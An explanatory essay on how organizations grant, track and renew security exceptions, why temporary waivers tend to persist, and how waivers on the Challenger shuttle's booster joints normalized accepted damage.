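# Security exceptions and waivers: how they are granted and why temporary ones become permanent

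## How security exceptions are requested, approved and meant to end

A security exception, also called a waiver, exemption or deviation, is permission not to follow a security rule. Companies, universities and government agencies set rules for their staff and systems, such as requiring a second proof of identity at every login or patching every server within thirty days. They grant exceptions when urgent work cannot wait or a system cannot comply. Someone requests the exception, and someone with authority approves it, usually for a limited time. In practice, it often outlasts its end date or the reason for it.

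Exceptions exist because the people who write a rule for ten thousand machines have the typical machine in mind. Suppose a finance team has to file a report with a regulator by the end of March. The only tool that produces the report is nine years old and accepts only a password, while the company's login rule demands a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The vendor has promised an update for June. The company could miss the deadline, drop the second factor for everybody, or quietly let the team ignore the rule. Giving this team written permission to use the tool until the end of June is better than any of those. The rule stays in place for everyone else, and the security staff know where the weak login is.

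Other exceptions have different causes. The University of Texas at Austin, which last revised its exception process on 20 November 2026, accepts five grounds for a request. Immediate compliance may disrupt critical operations, as it would for the finance team. The department may have another solution that protects equally well. It may have a better solution than the standard prescribes, in which case the exception runs until the university can review the solution and update the standard. The system may be an old one due for retirement. Or the department may lack the resources to comply. Some of these grounds last much longer than others. A system's retirement has a date, at least in principle, but a department can lack resources indefinitely.

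### From request to closure

The process starts with a written request. At Texas, it must describe the non-compliance, its expected length, the systems and the class of data on them, the risk, a plan for managing that risk by other means, and a date for reviewing progress toward compliance. If the risk is significant, the requester must also propose a way to measure whether the plan works. The system's IT owner must authorize the request before anyone submits it. Most of the early work therefore falls on the people who want the exception, and the organization takes on no new risk as long as they wait for an answer. For requests to open a machine to the public internet, Texas explicitly says that a pending request does not count as permission.

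The request needs a reason that will persuade someone outside the team. GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*, a page in the software company's public handbook, requires staff to have a justifiable business or research case and enough resources to maintain the non-standard technology properly. For the finance team, the second condition would mean that somebody has time to maintain the old tool until June as well as use it.

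The next step is the risk assessment. Under Kean University's *Exception Management Policy*, the requester writes the risk analysis and the information security office validates it. The requester usually knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a low risk estimate, so the reliability of the analysis depends heavily on how carefully the security office checks it.

The requester also proposes a compensating control, which is a substitute safeguard while the normal rule does not apply. Kean requires one in every exception. For the finance team, it might mean limiting the tool to connections from one office network and checking its login records weekly. GitLab gives the example of a person with administrator rights on a financially significant system, where the substitute is an audit log and a review of that person's actions. Someone has to read the finance tool's login records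 every week until June. If they stop in April, the company is taking a bigger risk than the approver accepted.

The approver's signature is a risk acceptance, meaning that a named official has decided to operate with a known weakness instead of fixing it. Organizations give this decision to different people. At Texas, the chief information security officer decides. At Kean, data owners approve exceptions that touch their systems, the chief information officer approves high-risk ones, and the legal and compliance staff must agree if a regulation is at stake. At GitLab, the requester must first persuade a department head or the people who maintain the rule, depending on the type of request. The team that owns the policy then decides, with advice from compliance staff. If the business side appeals, the company's lawyers write an opinion on the risks, and the chief executive and chief financial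 officer make the final decision.

The person who approves an exception is accountable for the risk, but the loss falls largely on others. If an attacker guesses the finance tool's password, the approver may have to explain why they approved the exception. The company and the customers whose records leak will bear the loss, although the customers had no part in the decision.

An approval should also carry an end date. GitLab has labels for requests of 30, 60 and 365 days. For an ordinary exception, Texas asks only for an expected length and a review date. This is weaker than an end date, when the permission stops, because at a review somebody only looks at how the work is going. For machines open to the internet, the university also asks for an expiration date. The security office then records the exception, with its owner, reason and end date, in the organization's exception register. At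 Kean, the office checks the register every quarter.

Written procedures tend to give the least detail about the final stage, but Illinois State University's *Security Exemption Procedure* is unusually specific. When an exemption expires, the security office receives a ticket in its task system, and the department head and the requester receive an email. The office then checks with the system's owner or the department whether the original problem is gone. If so, the office closes the ticket; otherwise, the department can restart the process by requesting a new exemption.

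When an exception expires under this procedure, a ticket appears, but the finance team's tool would go on accepting a password alone until someone changed its settings. Commercial register software can work in much the same way. In ServiceNow's *Request an exception using GRC* (governance, risk and compliance), the instructions for a common product of this type, a vulnerable item moves from "Deferred" back to "Open" when its exception expires. The weakness returns to someone's work list and remains until that person fixes it. Making the permission itself stop working on the expiry date is a different technique.

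The requester should have to do the work of renewing an exception. Kean asks for a new submission with an updated risk analysis at least 30 days before the old exception expires, and GitLab asks for a new request and a new approval. But if nobody renews or closes the exception, the requester can keep using the tool without doing anything, while the security office has to follow up and the risk remains unchanged.

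### What different rulebooks demand

The universities and GitLab wrote procedures for themselves. Above them sit general standards, which vary a great deal in how much they ask.

The loosest is the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), a voluntary list of security goals from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organization following its item ID.RA-07 should manage its changes and exceptions, assess their effect on risk, record them and track them. The item sets no maximum length for an exception and doesn't require any to be closed, so an organization could meet it with a well-kept register of exceptions that never end.

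US federal agencies work from a more detailed NIST catalogue of controls. Under control RA-7, whose explanatory text appears in Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*, officials can accept, reject or reduce a risk. If they choose to reduce it but cannot finish immediately, they must open an entry in a plan of action and milestones, the government's list of known weaknesses, the steps promised to fix them and the completion dates. An accepted risk needs no such entry, so RA-7 does not require an end date for it. Individual agencies can add limits, such as the one-year limit at the Internal Revenue Service.

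Federal practice also differs in who gives final approval. Companies that sell cloud services to the government go through a program called FedRAMP. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* covers requests to depart from the program's rules on fixing vulnerabilities. Any employee can submit one. The vulnerability team reviews the technical side, and a compliance officer reviews the rest and moves an approved request into the plan of action and milestones. An authorizing official, who in FedRAMP is a government official responsible for an agency's use of the service, makes the final decision. The person who accepts the risk therefore does not work for the company that would save money by leaving the flaw unfixed, unlike the approvers in all the internal procedures above.

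Businesses that handle payment-card data follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A business that cannot meet a requirement as written, because of a documented technical or business constraint, may use a compensating control instead. This substitute has to meet the intent of the original requirement, provide about as much protection, and go beyond what the standard already requires elsewhere. An assessor evaluates it again at every annual assessment, and if it passes, the business counts as compliant. A substitute can keep passing for years, and the arrangement puts no pressure on the business to meet the original requirement.

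| Rule | Who decides | Time limit | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin | Chief information security officer, after the IT owner | Review date; also an expiration date for machines open to the internet | For machines open to the internet, renewal before expiration |
| GitLab | Policy owner, after the department head or rule maintainers | Expiration date | New request and approval |
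| Kean University | Security office, plus data owners, chief information officer or lawyers in some cases | 12 months at most | New request and updated risk analysis |
| Illinois State University | Department head, then chief information security officer | A finite period, with no stated maximum | New request |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ID.RA-07 | Left to the organization | None | Left to the organization |
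| NIST control RA-7 | Agency officials | Completion dates for promised fixes, none for accepted risks | Left to the agency |
| Payment-card standard | Assessor evaluates the substitute | None | Passing each annual assessment |

### Rules that admit permanence

Under Kean's policy, every exception is temporary, even if some need renewing. US defense officials gave up that idea when they wrote the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive but unclassified government information. The rule, Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has separate categories for weaknesses that a contractor can fix and those it cannot.

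eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, defines an enduring exception as a special case, either a circumstance or a system, in which the contractor cannot feasibly fix the weakness and comply in full with the program's security requirements. The examples include medical devices, test equipment, industrial control systems, and systems that have to copy the configuration of equipment already in the field. The contractor must document the circumstance in its system security plan, the formal description of how it meets the requirements. It does not need a plan for fixing it.

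A temporary deficiency is a weakness that the contractor has discovered and can feasibly correct, with a fix already available or on its way. It normally arises after the contractor has put a requirement in place. The standard example is government-validated encryption software that needs a patch, when the patched version is no longer validated. A deficiency can also qualify during a first roll-out if it affects only a very small set of equipment, so the finance team's tool might count if its company were a defense contractor. The contractor must list the deficiency and how it will correct it in an operational plan of action.

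eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets "no standard duration" for a temporary deficiency, and the operational plan of action contains no timeline. The contractor does need evidence of reviews and of progress toward a correction. With that evidence, an assessor scores the requirement as met. An enduring exception also scores as met once the contractor has described it, along with any mitigations, in the security plan.

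The rule instead sets a hard deadline for fixing requirements that the contractor fails at its assessment. Level 2, the middle of the program's three levels, has 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails, depending on how much damage the gap could do. It can still get a conditional status with at least 88 points, or 80%, if it puts the failures in a plan of action and milestones. Only one-point gaps may go into the plan, except for the three-point gap of using encryption that works but lacks government validation. Six requirements may not go in at all, including the security plan itself and escorting visitors. The contractor then has 180 days to close every gap and confirm it with a second assessment. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires, and the contractor can lose its eligibility for contracts that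 require that status.

The time allowed to fix a flaw therefore depends on how it is classified. If an assessor scores it as a failed requirement, the contractor has 180 days to fix it. If the contractor can show that the same flaw is a temporary deficiency, there is no fixed deadline, and if it is an enduring exception, it doesn't have to be fixed at all. I expect contractors to notice this, though the rule at least makes them write down which kind of weakness they think they have.

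For now contractors mostly make that judgment about themselves. The program's first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. A second phase, due a year later, would have required independent assessors for many contracts, but the Defense Department (now using the name Department of War) suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the cost was driving small businesses away and that there were too few approved assessors to do the work by November, according to the department's announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026). The first-phase duties remain, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, including the 180-day limit and a yearly affirmation of compliance. A senior representative of the contractor must make that affirmation by name, and false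 scores can be expensive. In June 2026 the company Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to settle allegations that it had reported a nearly perfect self-assessment score that a government audit found highly inaccurate.

The suspension is itself a large exception and, like many exceptions, it has become more entrenched. It came with a 60-day review, but on 3 September, before the 60 days were up, the department issued a class deviation, which orders contracting officers to depart from the normal regulation across a whole category of contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reported that this makes the pause harder to reverse. In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

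Officials can also waive the CMMC requirements for a single procurement or a class of procurements before they invite bids. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's long-term viability and would leave its underlying problems unsolved. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey in which 78.2% of contractors surveyed were still working toward certification or already had independent Level 2 certification, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. The survey came from Redspin, which employs certified CMMC assessors and so has some interest in the results.

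### Lapsed, obsolete and standing exceptions

People who complain that temporary exceptions become permanent may have any of several situations in mind, and the finance team's tool can illustrate them.

A lapsed exception is past its end date but still in effect. The team's permission ran out on 30 June, and in September the tool still accepts a password alone, although nobody decided to let this continue.

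An exception is obsolete once its original reason is gone, whether or not its end date has passed. Suppose the vendor delivers the update early, in April. The team could then comply, but its exception is valid until June, so it may well leave the new login feature switched off.

A standing exception has no end date, or its owners keep renewing it. If the vendor never delivers and the company approves another year every June, the exception is a standing one, even though its paperwork is in order.

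The categories overlap. If the vendor is late with the update, the exception can lapse in June while the reason for it is still valid, and the team needs to renew it. If the update has arrived and the company keeps renewing the exception anyway, it is both standing and obsolete, but a register would show nothing wrong.

An exception can become obsolete within three weeks or remain justified for years. For example, a contractor may have a test bench that has to match the configuration of a radio already in military use. Bringing the bench up to current security standards would break that match and make the tests worthless. Ten years later, the exception may be as sound as when it was signed, provided the radio is still in service and someone still maintains the safeguards around the bench.

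This makes some problems much easier to count than others. An auditor can find exceptions that are past their end dates by checking the register, and can see which are still in effect by checking the systems. To find the obsolete ones, the auditor has to ask each system's owner whether the reason for the exception still holds, and the owner may be the person who would have to do the work if it doesn't.

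## Explanations of why temporary exceptions last

In an exception register that is several years old, most of the open entries are likely to be old. This can be true even if most temporary exceptions do not become permanent, as simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows.

### Counting what is still open

Suppose an organization grants ten exceptions a month. Eight close after three months, and the other two never close. From the third month on, 24 of the short exceptions are open at any time, eight from each of the last three months, while the permanent ones accumulate at two a month. After five years, 120 of the 600 exceptions granted, or 20%, are permanent, but they make up 83% of the 144 exceptions still open on the register.

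The 83% permanent share also depends on the age of the register. The share is 50% after one year and 91% after ten, even though people have not become more careless. An auditor who compared the two years could easily mistake the increase for a decline in discipline.

Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The longer an exception lasts, the more likely it is to be open on the day someone looks. A list of closed exceptions has the opposite bias. After five years, 456 exceptions have closed in this example, all after three months, which makes the process look excellent. Both errors can be avoided by following exceptions from the day of approval and counting those still open along with those that closed. This gives a survival curve, which shows the share still in force at each age. Here it would drop from 100% to 20% at three months and then stay flat.

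The snapshot is the right measure of the organization's current exposure, which includes all 144 because an attacker can use any weakness that exists today. But predicting what will probably happen to a newly granted exception requires the 20%.

### What a yearly review does

Real exceptions don't divide so neatly into short and endless. Many come up for renewal, often once a year, since rules such as the 12-month limit at Kean University force a new decision. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each yearly review renews an exception with probability r. Every exception gets its first year, a fraction r of them get a second, r² get a third, and so on. The average life in years is therefore

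1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

If reviewers consider each exception once a year and renew half the time, the average exception lasts two years. It lasts ten years if they renew 90% of the time, and twenty if they renew 95% of the time. A reviewer who refuses one request in ten instead of one in twenty halves the average life, though the two reviewers would be hard to tell apart on any given day. At a 90% renewal rate, about 35% of exceptions survive ten reviews in a row, with a new signature each time.

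The formula assumes that every exception has the same chance of renewal. Suppose instead that half of them have a 50% chance at each review and half have a 95% chance. At the first review, reviewers renew about 73% of the total. By the sixth, nearly all the exceptions with a 50% chance have gone, so reviewers renew 93% of what is left, even though their standards haven't changed. A renewal rate that rises with age is therefore poor evidence that people have grown used to an exception or that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

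There are several competing explanations for why two in ten exceptions never close and why reviewers say yes nine times out of ten. An investigator should expect to find different evidence depending on which explanation is correct.

### Neglect, cost and dependence

The simplest explanation is that removing the exception is nobody's job. In the earlier example of the finance team with the password-only tool, the team wants its report filed, the IT owner wants the tool to keep running, and the security office wants the exception closed but doesn't control the tool's settings. For machines open to the internet, the University of Texas at Austin (2026) tries to prevent this by making the owner renew the exception early whenever the exposed assets, services, ownership or risk materially change. Including ownership is sensible because an exception can easily last longer than its owner stays in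 the job.

If neglect is the main cause, a register should contain many lapsed exceptions and the names of people who left long ago. Removals should come in bursts after audits. Above all, assigning someone to remove exceptions, and giving them time to do it, should fix most of the problem.

Temporary exceptions may last because they are easier to add than to remove. Someone who exempts an account from two-factor login knows exactly what they need, but whoever removes the exemption two years later has to find out which tasks still log in with only a password, and the analyst who knew may have left. Engineers are also more likely to be blamed for removing an exception than for leaving it in place. If an engineer turns on the second factor and a report to the regulator fails that night, everyone knows whose fault it was, but if the engineer leaves the setting alone, there will most likely be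 no problem. If this explanation is right, exceptions should persist even when a named owner gets regular reminders. They should last longest where nobody wrote down the original reason, and many should end only when the organization scraps the whole system, since nobody then has to work out what the exception was for.

Exceptions can also last because other systems depend on them, and in these cases people know what would break. Suppose an exception lets the finance tool accept unattended logins, and the payroll team builds an overnight job that relies on them. The audit team then builds a monthly report on payroll's output. By the second year, ending the exception means rebuilding two things that nobody mentioned in the original request. If dependence is the usual reason exceptions last, the number of systems connected to an exception should predict its survival better than its age does,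 and removal should be much easier in the first few months than later. Talking to the owners should also help identify the obstacle. If they don't know what would break, that suggests lost knowledge, and a cautious trial removal might settle the matter, but if they can list everything that would break, they need a budget to replace it.

### Defaults and approvers

How long an exception lasts may also depend on what happens when nobody acts. Under rules like those at Kean University, permission ends by default. An organization could instead let exceptions continue until a reviewer objects. If defaults matter a great deal, two departments with the same systems and risks but opposite defaults should have exceptions that last for very different lengths of time. Where exceptions continue by default, renewals should also take minutes and reuse last year's text. The default would then be raising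 r even though the need for the exception had not changed.

Another explanation is the approver's incentives, since the loss falls mostly on others. A finance director who gets credit for filing on time has a reason to renew too readily, but a security officer who would be blamed for a breach and gets no credit for the filing has a reason to refuse too often. So exceptions should last longest where the approver benefits from the work and someone else would suffer the loss. An organization that moves the decision from one kind of official to the other can test this by comparing renewal rates before and after.

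Even an approver who bore the whole loss might misjudge it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbors, the cargo, the passengers, the schedule and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in their own area. None of them could judge the ship's defenses as a whole, because those depended on choices in other departments.

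Security exceptions can combine in the same way. Suppose an official allows the finance tool to keep its weak, password-only login because it accepts connections only from one office network. Six months later, a different official lets contractors connect to that network from home. Both approvals may be reasonable given what each official knew, but together they let contractors reach the tool from their home laptops with only a password. If officials often approve exceptions without knowing about related ones, approvers who can see every exception affecting a system will probably refuse more of them.

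### Drift under production pressure

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, intolerable workload, and unsafe work. Management pushes people away from the first by demanding efficiency, and people move away from the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Staff vary how they work from day to day, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures turn this variation into a steady migration toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this migration, but only while someone keeps them going.

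This migration is harder to notice when several safeguards protect the same thing, because breaking one has no immediate, visible effect. The person who should read the finance tool's login records every week can skip a week, then a month, and nothing will seem to go wrong. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses are likely to decay systematically where cost pressure dominates. Diane Vaughan described a closely related idea, the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed. The problem can be worse in attack-detection software, where an exception may silence the alert that would have shown the exception was a mistake.

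His main examples of this migration were the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. They are good evidence that cost pressure can weaken an organization's defenses before a disaster. But they don't include organizations that faced the same pressure and had no accident, so they can't show how often pressure produces drift or how often drift leads to an accident.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, gave the idea a narrower form in *Friendly Fire*, where he defined "practical drift" as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* says that Rasmussen looked at external pressures and Snook at the internal sociology of organizations. That contrast is slightly too simple, because in Rasmussen's model the workers themselves look for ways to reduce their effort.

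Snook's case was an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military investigations, says that fighters were normally supposed to search the zone by radar at the start of each mission before any other aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that the helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to Zakhu, a town inside the zone. Nobody told the fighter pilots about it. On the day of the accident, the helicopters entered about an hour before the F-15s, whose pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area.

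The coordination around the exception drifted, although no one has reported that the exception itself did. After the mission changed in September 1991, the command abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army and Air Force and never updated its operations plan. Controllers on the radar plane were supposed to hand each aircraft over to a second controller when it entered the zone. They had stopped doing this with helicopters, Leveson and colleagues suggest, probably because two handovers for a short visit seemed inefficient. This habit, which saved some effort but which no written procedure authorized, is a plain example of practical drift.

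The accounts disagree about how the habit mattered. Snook blamed the missing handover that day on a computer terminal failure that disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues object that the first controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. They also write that the practice seemed safe until the helicopters flew deeper into the zone than usual. But according to Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, the helicopters had often flown that far in the previous three years. If the book is right, the danger had long existed and the crews had been lucky, which fits the drift theory better than a sudden change in the flights would.

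Other facts fit the drift explanation less well. Drift is supposed to be hard to see, but helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. According to GAO, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders within 24 hours of the shootdown, so the correction did not depend on a large budget or on recovering lost technical knowledge. The overall commander had assumed that every squadron already received the helicopter schedules, because he saw them at briefings for F-16 pilots. The head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them, but the head of the F-15 squadron had not. That looks more like neglect, or like Rasmussen's decision makers who cannot see the whole picture. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, so the shootdown is a poor case for isolating any one cause.

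If security exceptions drift, their terms should loosen from one renewal to the next. The finance team's first approval might cover one tool and one office network, and require a weekly check of the records. If the third renewal covers four tools and requires only a monthly check, with no new reason for either change, the terms have loosened. This should happen faster during budget cuts and before deadlines. An investigator would have to compare successive versions of the same exceptions, because sorting alone could raise the renewal rate across the whole register.

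### When renewal is the right decision

A temporary exception may also last because the rule is wrong for the work in question. In that case, renewing the exception every year is the right decision rather than a failure.

Rasmussen argued that people who write instructions usually consider one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once, and that the writers can't foresee every local condition. He wrote that in practice workers never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following theirs exactly. Even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are unusually strict, he considered operators' violations "quite rational" given their workload and the time available. If he is right, many departures from a rule will happen whether or not anyone approves them. With a written exception, the organization at least knows about the departure and can require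 a compensating control.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security similarly advises organizations to avoid exceptions where possible, but its safeguard *S 2.380 Granting exceptions* says that making one is always better than insisting on a policy that is impossible to follow in a specific case. Santa Clara University's *Information Security Exception Process* (2013) applies when the cost of fixing a system greatly exceeds the risk of leaving it non-compliant, which may still be true a year later.

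Suppose that replacing the finance tool would cost $300,000, and that the weak login adds a 1% chance each year of a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, or $50,000 over ten years. A reviewer who renews the exception ten times in a row would be right each time. A hard deadline would make the company spend $250,000 more than it saved or, more likely, tempt the team to keep using the tool secretly.

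The case for renewal can be sound in principle, but it depends heavily on the 1% estimate, which often comes from the team that wants to keep the tool. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and a replacement pays for itself in six years. The $500,000 also has to include what customers would lose, which a company may be inclined to leave out.

*S 2.380 Granting exceptions* notes that frequent exceptions can be a sign that the policy needs changing. If forty departments hold the same exception for the same technical reason, the security office should probably rewrite the rule, which would remove forty entries from the register. But forty exceptions can also accumulate because an approver never refuses a request. In that case, rewriting the rule would reduce the number of exceptions without making the machines any more secure.

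The register doesn't show whether a standing exception is justified or just renewed out of habit, but the difference should appear when circumstances change. Suppose fifty teams have exceptions because their tools can't handle a second factor, and a vendor then releases an update that fixes half of the tools. If reviewers are managing the exceptions, most of the 25 for updated tools should close within a few months, while the other 25 stay open. If the cause is neglect, the two groups should close at about the same rate. Exceptions for updated tools could also stay open because removing them takes a lot of work or because other systems depend on them, so the security office might offer to send an engineer to do the work. Neglectful teams will have little reason to refuse, whereas teams with dependent systems will have specific objections.

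*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of exceptions written into attack-detection rules, found no sign that people revisit the most dangerous exceptions first, as they also should under careful management. Removal did not depend on whether other rules covered the same attack technique (p = 0.49). This counts against careful management, but only 71 of the 1,339 exceptions compared had no other rule covering the technique, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

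When no vendor update provides a test, an organization can take a random sample of its old exceptions, remove the dates and approvers' names, and mix them with new requests. Reviewers then decide each one as if it were new, using a fresh risk estimate from someone outside the requesting team. If they approve nearly all the old ones, the rule probably needs a lasting exception for that work. If they refuse half, the refused ones lasted for some reason other than their merits.

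## Space shuttle waivers and the normalization of deviance

Few organizations publish the successive versions of an exception, so outsiders can seldom check whether its terms loosened over the years. They can for the part that failed on the US space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential inquiry made the space agency, NASA, hand over its records on that part. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later spent years studying more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and developed her theory of the normalization of deviance from that work.

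Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of steel segments stacked end to end, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary. Putty filled the gap in front of the rings to protect them from the heat. A contractor, Thiokol, made the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

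### From no damage to acceptable damage

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage. A separate NASA rule from 1977 required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe," meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully if one part failed. The joint met that rule only if the secondary O-ring worked.

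Doubts about the secondary ring began before the first flight. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Marshall engineers objected in two memos. In the second, from January 1979, they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable." The commission found no reply to either memo. In 1980, NASA listed the joint as having a backup, although it admitted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure had risen.

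On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working as a backup at about 40% of the motor's maximum pressure. In December they moved the joint to Criticality 1, the class for single failures that can destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the agency had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this.

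Some of the people who approved the waiver were not fully convinced it was necessary. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle program manager, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. For two more years, engineers and managers went on citing the backup seal as a reason to fly, even though the official record listed no backup.

The next damage to a joint between segments came in February 1984. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and Thiokol and Marshall set a limit. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall recorded that the damage was no obstacle to future launches. In a little over two years, the acceptable erosion had gone from nothing to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%.

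One of the safety checks was making the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks, and the air blew small holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. At the joint between booster and nozzle, 12% of flights had ring damage or escaping gas when the check used 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Both organizations knew this but raised the pressure anyway, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leaking ring.

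During the coldest shuttle launch up to that time, in January 1985, soot got past primary O-rings, and a secondary O-ring showed the effect of heat for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." In an 18-page briefing, its engineers had named low temperature as a factor. The version that reached the top-level review was one page long and didn't mention temperature.

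In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. The supposed maximum was based on the assumption that the primary ring would seal.

### The constraint that did not stop a launch

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a serious open problem was a constraint until someone resolved it or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

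He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required his team to present the latest damage at each flight review and show that it was within their experience. This test is weaker than the written one, because damage that has happened before passes even if it is certain to happen again. Five of those six flights came back with erosion or heat marks on a nozzle seal.

NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers one level up. It did not, and the commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any flight review briefing.

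A clerical clean-up finally removed the constraint. In December 1985, according to Brian Russell of Thiokol, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while serving on the task force still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system mistakenly marked the problem closed. Challenger therefore flew with no record of a waiver or even of a constraint. Setting a target for clearing old entries from an exception register creates the same risk, because marking an entry closed is much quicker than fixing the system.

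On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold. The managers considered only the earlier flights with joint damage, whose joint temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and saw no pattern. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees. The joints between segments had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer and on all four flights at 63 degrees or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300, though this calculation uses a cutoff chosen after seeing the data.

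### Vaughan's explanation

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she began the research expecting to write about misconduct. She checked the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's account against NASA's procedures. By her reading, all three followed the rules.

She then asked why careful people, following procedure, accepted more and more damage. She found a cycle in the records. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analyzed it, formally accepted the risk, and launched. When the shuttle came back safely, the accepted damage became the precedent for the next review. Reviewers compared new damage with what they had accepted last time, and no longer with the original expectation of no damage.

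Vaughan's theory has two more parts, which explain why nobody broke the cycle. The first, which she calls the culture of production, is that budget cuts and a crowded launch schedule had made trade-offs between safety, cost and time seem ordinary to engineers as well as managers. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because boosters were expensive and sank if their parachutes failed. Eroded O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences."

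The other part is structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work can hide a danger even if nobody conceals anything. At the lowest level of flight review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts, but officials at the top level got two pages and ten minutes. Safety inspectors from outside the program came rarely and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

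According to Vaughan, the commissioners took "waive" to mean ignoring a rule, while at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review. If she is right, the paperwork helped normalize the risk. A company could then keep a complete, signed exception register and still come to treat its risks as normal, because each renewal makes the next one look better justified even when nobody has learned anything new.

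### Did NASA follow its own rules?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each time the shuttle survived a flight, officials worried less about the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison, arguing that engineers had analyzed the damage each time and believed the results.

Her argument is the stronger one for 1984, when there was a calculated maximum and a laboratory test to support it. The analysis after June 1985 is much harder to defend. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar calculation for the other joints was suspect too. He replied that the nozzle ring had probably never been capable of sealing, and that a leak check at 100 pounds had missed this but later checks at 200 pounds would not. His reply reasonably explained one bad ring,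 but it didn't correct the calculation.

The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every launch had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still have happened about one time in twenty. Challenger's final flight was the 25th shuttle launch, and it took place in much colder weather than any before it.

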